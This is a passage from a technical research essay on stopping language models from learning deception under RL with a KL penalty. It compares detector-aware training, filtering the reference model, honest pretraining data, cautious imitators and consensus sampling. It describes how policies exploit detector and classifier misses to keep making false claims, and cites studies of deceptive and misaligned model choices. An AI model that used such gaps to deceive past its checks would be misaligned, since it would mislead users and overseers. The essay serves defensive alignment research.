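The researchers tested this in Cundy and Gleave's setting, where the reward favours lies that a detector misses. Their detector caught 70 percent of lies, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 300 steps. They scored deceptive answers as zero and honest answers at their usual reward. All four prompt pairs they tried scored higher than ordinary training, including ordinary training with a stronger KL penalty. A strong enough KL penalty also prevented the model from learning to deceive, but it limited the reward more than the prompt pairs did.

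With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, recontextualization did slightly worse than ordinary training. The share of deceptive answers fell from 11.2 percent to 6.0 percent with recontextualization and to 4.4 percent with ordinary training. (Elsewhere the researchers give the starting share as 25 percent.) Recontextualization also earned a lower reward for honest answers. The method therefore helps most when the detector is poor, but developers may not know how poor their detector is.

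Recontextualization changes the user's instructions but not a frame that the policy writes for itself. If the policy opened its answer with a sales pitch, the pitch would remain after the training prompt changed. A version aimed at framing could generate plain, factual answers and train the model on them as responses to requests for advertisements. This might make the model more honest in advertisements but worse at writing them. In the original experiment, the model followed instructions somewhat less well after recontextualized training with the weaker detector.

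*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a related idea. The model answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue or an attempt to get around its safety training. The added text again comes from the user. A natural extension would treat the policy's own opening as the added text and train the model to make the same factual claims after a pitch as it makes without one.

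### Errors, lost uses and hidden frames

Both the surcharge and the counterfactual reference need a classifier to recognise frames, and training would exploit its mistakes. If it misses one advertising opening in ten, the policy can use only the missed kind, as with the unlabelled stories earlier, and still make ten false claims in about 70 percent of its answers at β = 0.1. The share falls to 19 percent if the classifier misses one opening in a hundred, and to about 2 percent if it misses one in a thousand. A larger surcharge would not reduce these figures, because it never applies to the openings the classifier misses.

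Commenters on the recontextualization post discussed a similar difficulty. One suggested using a classifier that takes little compute to find the prompts that need the method. One of the researchers replied that if a misbehaviour is hard to detect with the reward signal, it may also be hard to detect with a classifier, though a very low threshold might catch most cases. For frames, a low threshold would flag many innocent openings.

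A surcharge on unrequested fiction would remove useful kinds of writing. Someone who asks how inflation works may understand it better through an invented story about a baker. Suppose the reference includes such a story in 5 percent of its answers and the judge gives those answers an extra 0.3 points. At β = 0.1, training would raise the share to 51 percent. With a surcharge of half a point, it would fall to 0.7 percent. Exempting stories that the answer clearly labels as invented would preserve most of this use without misleading readers, but the exemption would have to be narrow, so that a label on the story does not excuse a false claim about inflation elsewhere in the answer.

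The most serious difficulty is frames that leave no recognisable opening. In the earlier example of a hidden speaker, each false claim makes the next more likely, and ten of them incur a penalty of 6.8 nats without any sales language. The counterfactual reference gives the same 6.8 nats because there is no opening to delete. Even when the answer opens like an advertisement, deleting the opening may not help much if the reference can infer the deceptive speaker from the remaining claims. The total penalty would then be 11.4 nats instead of 35, and a policy could avoid 4.6 of those nats by leaving out the opening.

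Developers could look for such frames without naming a genre. They could compare the probability the reference assigns to each claim with and without the policy's earlier text, and examine claims whose probability rises sharply when that text is included. But good explanations also make later sentences more likely, so a large rise does not by itself indicate deception. Deleting everything the policy wrote before each claim would raise the hidden speaker's total to 28.6 nats. It would also make the reference score every sentence as if it opened the answer, penalizing any text whose sentences depend on one another.

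## Can the reference be made honest before training is anchored to it?

A context-dependent penalty fails when the deceptive frame has no recognisable opening, because the reference model still assigns high probability to the lies that follow. Developers could instead change the reference model so that it rarely or never produces dishonest text in any context, and only then start training with the KL penalty.

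### Filtering as a change to the reward

Suppose developers have an honesty score h(x, y) between 0 and 1 for every answer y to a prompt x. They can multiply the reference's probability for each answer by its score and rescale:

ρ_h(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · h(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average score of the reference's answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with a score of 0 gets zero probability, and a score of 0.5 halves an answer's probability relative to that of an answer with a score of 1.

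The logarithm of ρ_h is log ρ + log h − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ ρ_h) = KL(π ‖ ρ) − E[log h(x, y)] + log Z(x), with y drawn from π

Training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward. The term in Z does not depend on the policy, so training against the filtered reference has the same optimum as training against the old reference with β · log h added to the reward. Filtering is therefore only as good as the honesty score. If a misleading answer scores high, the filtered reference gives it about as much probability as before.

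By the same identity, a filter is weaker when β is small. A score of 0.05 takes 0.3 points off the reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.03 at β = 0.01. Developers with a reliable score could instead subtract a larger, fixed amount from the reward. The practical advantage of filtering is that people can check a fixed collection of text once, slowly and with expensive tools, whereas a reward needs a score for each new answer. Without a KL penalty, an honest reference matters only as the model from which training starts.

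### How many lies can get through?

Let m be the fraction of deceptive answers that pass the filter, and suppose almost all honest answers pass. Making deception certain then adds about log(1/m) more nats of KL divergence than it did before filtering. The table applies this to the supplement example, where the judge gives one extra point for ten false claims.

| Deceptive answers that pass | Added nats | Total nats | Optimal share at β = 0.1 | Optimal share at β = 0.2 |
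|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 6.8 | 96% | 14% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 8.0 | 88% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 9.8 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 11.4 | 19% | 0.2% |

Even if a filter catches 95 percent of deceptive answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still deceives more than half the time. To raise the total KL to 30 nats, the figure for an ordinary answer with independent errors, the filter could miss only about one in eleven billion deceptive answers.

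The lie detector that Cundy and Gleave trained gives an idea of realistic miss rates. At a cautious threshold, it caught about 35 percent of lies and wrongly flagged no honest answers. At a strict threshold, it caught 99.8 percent of lies but wrongly flagged 25 percent of honest answers. If a filter performed this well on the supplement answers, the cautious threshold would add only 0.4 nats, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would deceive in 94 percent of its answers. The strict threshold would add 5.9 nats and reduce that share to 6 percent. The 5.9 nats already accounts for losing a quarter of the honest answers, which subtracts only 0.3 nats if the loss is spread evenly. But the detector was tested on short answers like those it had learned from, and it relied partly on how they were phrased.

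A filter has an advantage over the context-dependent penalties. It checks what an answer claims, so it also works when the user requested the advertisement or when the deceptive speaker has no recognisable style. For requested advertisements, a 5 percent miss rate would reduce the optimal rate of answers with ten false claims at β = 0.5 from 47 to 4 percent. But a filter that only checks whether each sentence is true would do little about paltering.

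### Removing lies or removing genres

Developers could filter out whole genres, such as advertising, instead of individual lies. Recognising a sales pitch is probably easier than checking its claims, because it requires no knowledge of the product. If a genre filter misses a fraction m of advertisements, entering the frame adds a further log(1/m) nats, the same increase as with a deception filter that has that miss rate. A genre filter that misses 1 percent would therefore also leave the optimal policy deceiving in 19 percent of its answers at β = 0.1.

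The genre filter also removes honest advertisements, and a broader one would remove fiction, debate speeches and letters of recommendation. If the broader filter left the reference model so unfamiliar with stories that it wrote one for only one in every thousand requests, a policy that always wrote the requested story would diverge from the reference by 6.9 nats, a penalty of 0.69 points at β = 0.1. The penalty would apply even if everyone understood that the story was invented. Such a filter also cannot catch a hidden deceptive speaker, or an excuse in the model's reasoning that belongs to no genre.

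Developers could apply the genre filter only to unrequested frames. This is equivalent to the surcharge from the previous section, because subtracting s points has the same effect as setting h to exp(−s/β). At β = 0.1, a half-point surcharge is the same as letting through 0.7 percent of unrequested frames. But most web pages have no request attached, so developers would have to apply this filter to fine-tuning data or at scoring time.

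Filtering for lies alone can nearly remove a genre. Suppose a program checks each claim in the supplement answers, has an independent 30 percent chance of missing each false one, and discards any answer in which it finds one. About 70 percent of ordinary answers survive, but only one advertisement in 3,700. Advertisements fall from 1 percent of the reference's answers to four in a million, and making ten false claims now takes 18.5 nats of KL. Even a mediocre checker achieves this large improvement, because it must miss all ten lies for the answer to survive. If the misses are correlated, for instance because the checker knows nothing about supplements, most of the improvement disappears. Either way, discarding an advertisement also discards its true sentences.

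### What survives in pretraining data

Developers can build an honest reference by filtering or labeling the pretraining text, fine-tuning a finished model on honest answers, or keeping the old model and applying the honesty score whenever they compute the penalty. Filtering or labeling would have the deepest effect, because the reference would never learn to treat dishonest text as something to imitate.

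Developers routinely filter pretraining data, but usually not for lies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. The closest experiments concern harmful requests and misbehaving AI systems, and deception is only part of what they cover.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. Each model then went through ordinary safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

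| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rephrased versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| Also educational text about why such things are wrong | 20.0% |
| Also tags on harmful text, used when generating | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained on no unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. This result does not carry over directly to a KL reference, because the attacks supplied a harmful request, while a policy has to write its own frame. But it does show that filtering the training data does more than remove some of a model's answers. A reference model trained on very little dishonest advertising might seldom start an advertisement, yet behave unpredictably once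 the policy has written the opening of one.

The tags in the last row are closer to the reweighting formula. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict where it would appear. If a model learns such labels perfectly, conditioning it on the absence of the label gives exactly the filtered reference, with h equal to the probability that a text has no label. Their generation method roughly approximates this. At each step, it discards the half of the candidate continuations after which the marker is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Introducing the tags only during fine-tuning worked much worse, with about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeding. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up, found that ordinary generation was safest when the interventions began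 partway through pretraining, while tag-guided generation was safest when they began at the start.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because their training text describes misbehaving AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, on topics such as deception, flattery and seeking power. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing nearly all discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, lowered this to 31 percent. Keeping all the text and adding about 1 percent invented documents in which AI systems behave well lowered it to 9 percent. On scenarios the invented documents did not cover, the three rates were 40, 22 and 6 percent.

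If we read the first set of rates as the probability of a misaligned choice on a single question, making that choice certain takes 0.8 nats with the unfiltered model, 1.2 with the filtered one and 2.4 with the one that read the added documents. Filtering added only 0.4 nats. The misaligned choices that remained after filtering must have other sources, such as what the model had learned from text about people.

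The benefit of the added documents lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fully trained model chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But it scored up to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and tested only choices between two written options, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would write ten false claims in an advertisement.

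### Marking who said it

Filtering out an advertisement that says a supplement cures arthritis also removes evidence that companies make such claims, but keeping it teaches the model to make them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the text but recording who said it.

Their design sorts all training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements become factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In their example, the false claim that the Earth is accelerating upward enters the data as a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated it in 2025.

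A model trained on such records could still learn only what people say. So the design adds a hidden variable for whether each claim is true, and training estimates the probability that it is true from how well its truth would help explain all the records together. A false advertisement might then be best explained by the company's wish to sell, and its claim given a low probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the organisation Bengio founded to build the system, explains that the trained model takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true, rather than writing text in anyone's voice.

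A model that estimates whether claims are true could not serve as the reference model directly, since a KL penalty needs a probability for every possible answer, but it could supply the honesty score h. Suppose it gives each true claim about the supplement a 95 percent chance of being true and each false one a 5 percent chance, and developers multiply these numbers to get h. Log h would then be 29 nats lower for ten false claims than for ten true ones. Developers would still have to exempt fiction, and palters, which mislead using only true claims, would still pass.

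Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They also assume, but have not tested, that the model will learn to judge truth in areas where its data consist almost entirely of people's claims. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### Fine-tuning on honest answers

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, and many reference models already go through it. But training a reference model to answer plain questions honestly may do little to change its answers in a context where it deceives, just as the safety training that Qi and colleagues studied mostly changed the first few tokens of a response.

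The training data can include frames, though. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes two kinds of example. In one, the model answers honestly, often after instructions that encourage dishonesty. In the other, the assistant first gives a dishonest answer, the user asks whether it was honest, and the model learns to admit the lie. The second kind might stop one lie from making the next more likely, but only if the admission carries over to cases where nobody asks. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no special focus on honesty, also had high honesty scores, so part of any gain may come from ordinary assistant training.

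Whether training data are honest also depends on what the model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a program that removes any claim the base model does not recall from the training answers. The program prompts the model twice with each of five questions about a claim and checks whether the answers agree with it. This fits the definition of deception used here, which depends on what the model has grounds to believe, but it can remove true claims. For example, one training answer correctly attributed some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the small Qwen model named a U2 song all ten times, so the program replaced the answer with a refusal.

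Small amounts of bad data can matter more than the reweighting formula suggests. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1 percent harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 25 percent relative to the original model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear effect only at about 30 percent harmful examples. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that diluting misaligned medical examples with clean data reduced dishonesty only modestly. Under exact reweighting, a filter that leaves 1 percent of the deceptive answers leaves 1 percent of the deception. But a network can generalise from that remainder, so developers need to measure m on the finished reference model's answers rather than on its training data.

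### Applying the score during training

The third approach leaves the reference model as it is and computes log ρ + log h for each answer the policy writes. This gives the filtered reference exactly, without relying on the network to generalise correctly. Developers can also improve the score without retraining the model. They don't need to know Z(x), because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

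The policy then trains directly against the score, as it would against any reward. If h depends on the complete answer, its effect appears only at the end, and the training algorithm must determine which tokens caused it. A filtered reference that could be computed token by token would make the risky opening itself less likely. With the claim-by-claim checker above, for example, starting an advertisement would take 12.4 nats instead of 4.6.

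### Close to the imitator, far from the author

Suppose developers solve the filtering problem completely and train the reference on text by an author who never deceives. The reference still only imitates that author, so a trained model that stays close to the reference may not stay close to the author.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that guarantees that two towns each within a kilometre of a third are within two kilometres of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and an author can both have arbitrarily small divergences from an imitator while the policy's divergence from the author is infinite. This can happen in the earlier example, where the imitator gives deception a probability of 1 percent although the author never deceives, and it can happen with any smaller nonzero probability.

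The failure matters because neither stage of training limits the policy's divergence from the author, which is what developers care about. Imitation training reduces the author's divergence from the imitator, and the KL penalty limits the policy's divergence from the imitator.

In the supplement example, a reference with a 5 percent miss rate makes ten false claims in about one of every 19,000 answers. An author who never does this diverges from the reference by 0.00005 nats, so tests of how well the reference predicts honest text would barely reveal the problem. Yet a policy can deceive every time while diverging from the reference by 9.8 nats.

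Adding honest data would help, but slowly. To be 95 percent confident that an author deceives less often than some rate p, an observer who assumes nothing else needs about 3/p answers without a lie. Justifying a penalty of 9.8 nats would take 56,000 such answers, and justifying 30 nats would take 32 trillion. A model that generalises well can rule out lies with far less data, but then the size of the penalty depends on how well it generalises. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows a similar problem in new situations, where a Bayesian imitator has to assign some probability to behaviour that the author would never show.

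### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual Bayesian imitator, which averages over all the models that might describe the author, with a cautious one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed earlier. The cautious imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.

Suppose three candidate models describe an author who is about to make a claim about the supplement. Each model is weighted by how plausible it is given the data so far.

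| Model | Weight | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 95% | 5% |
| B | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |

The imitator first ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where the developers choose α. With α = 0.1, B needs a weight of at least 0.095 and stays, while C needs 0.1 and drops out. For each possible next step, the imitator then takes the lowest probability among the models it kept. This gives 95 percent for the true claim and zero for the false one. With the remaining 5 percent probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

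The ordinary average over all three models would give the false claim a probability of 6 percent, so a policy could always make it with a divergence of 2.8 nats. Under the cautious imitator, making the claim would give an infinite divergence. But if α were 0.3, B would drop out too, and the policy could again make the false claim, with a divergence of 3.0 nats.

The guarantee has two parts. First, suppose that the correct model of the author is among the candidates, and that α is smaller than δ times the weight it had before any data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator never drops the correct model. Second, as long as it keeps that model, its probability for any step is no higher than the author's own, because it takes a minimum that includes the author's. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger log-ratio, so

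KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ author)

Any limit on a policy's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the author, at least as strictly. If the author never does something, no policy with a finite divergence does it either.

The drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help. If the correct model started with a weight of one in a million and developers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The imitator then keeps many models, including some whose predictions don't match the author. The earlier work proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite over all time, so requests eventually become rare. They can still be a burden in long texts. An imitator that asks at 1 percent of tokens would finish a 400-token answer without help less than 2 percent of the time. The policy trained against it must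 also be able to stop and ask, since sometimes no action has a small divergence.

The guarantee only protects against errors from the imitator's uncertainty about the author, so it doesn't remove the author's own habits. If the trusted data include dishonest advertisements, the correct model gives them a non-negligible probability, and the guarantee allows a policy to write them. The data would still need filtering, because caution would only stop the imitator from adding deception of its own.

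No practical version exists. The calculation ranges over all computable models, and Cohen and colleagues consider finding a workable approximation an open problem. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend this where an error could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

### Agreement between several models

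*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. It needs k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody has to know which. In each round, a program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes that answer's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

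The probability of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models make ten false claims once in a billion answers and the third does so once in 930. With s = 2 and R = 10 rounds, the program makes ten false claims at most once in a hundred million answers, whereas a model picked at random would do so about once in 2,800.

The bound holds for every set of answers, including sets of one answer, so if developers used the program's output distribution as the reference, the KL penalty would be at most log R nats weaker than one based on the average of the safe models. With ten rounds, that is 2.3 nats. Kalai and colleagues did not study KL penalties, and their experiments used invented distributions and image generation.

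Their main concern is that even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the program rarely answers. To guard against deception, the models also need to be honest for independent reasons. Models that learned from the same dishonest advertisements could agree on a false claim, and the program would accept it.
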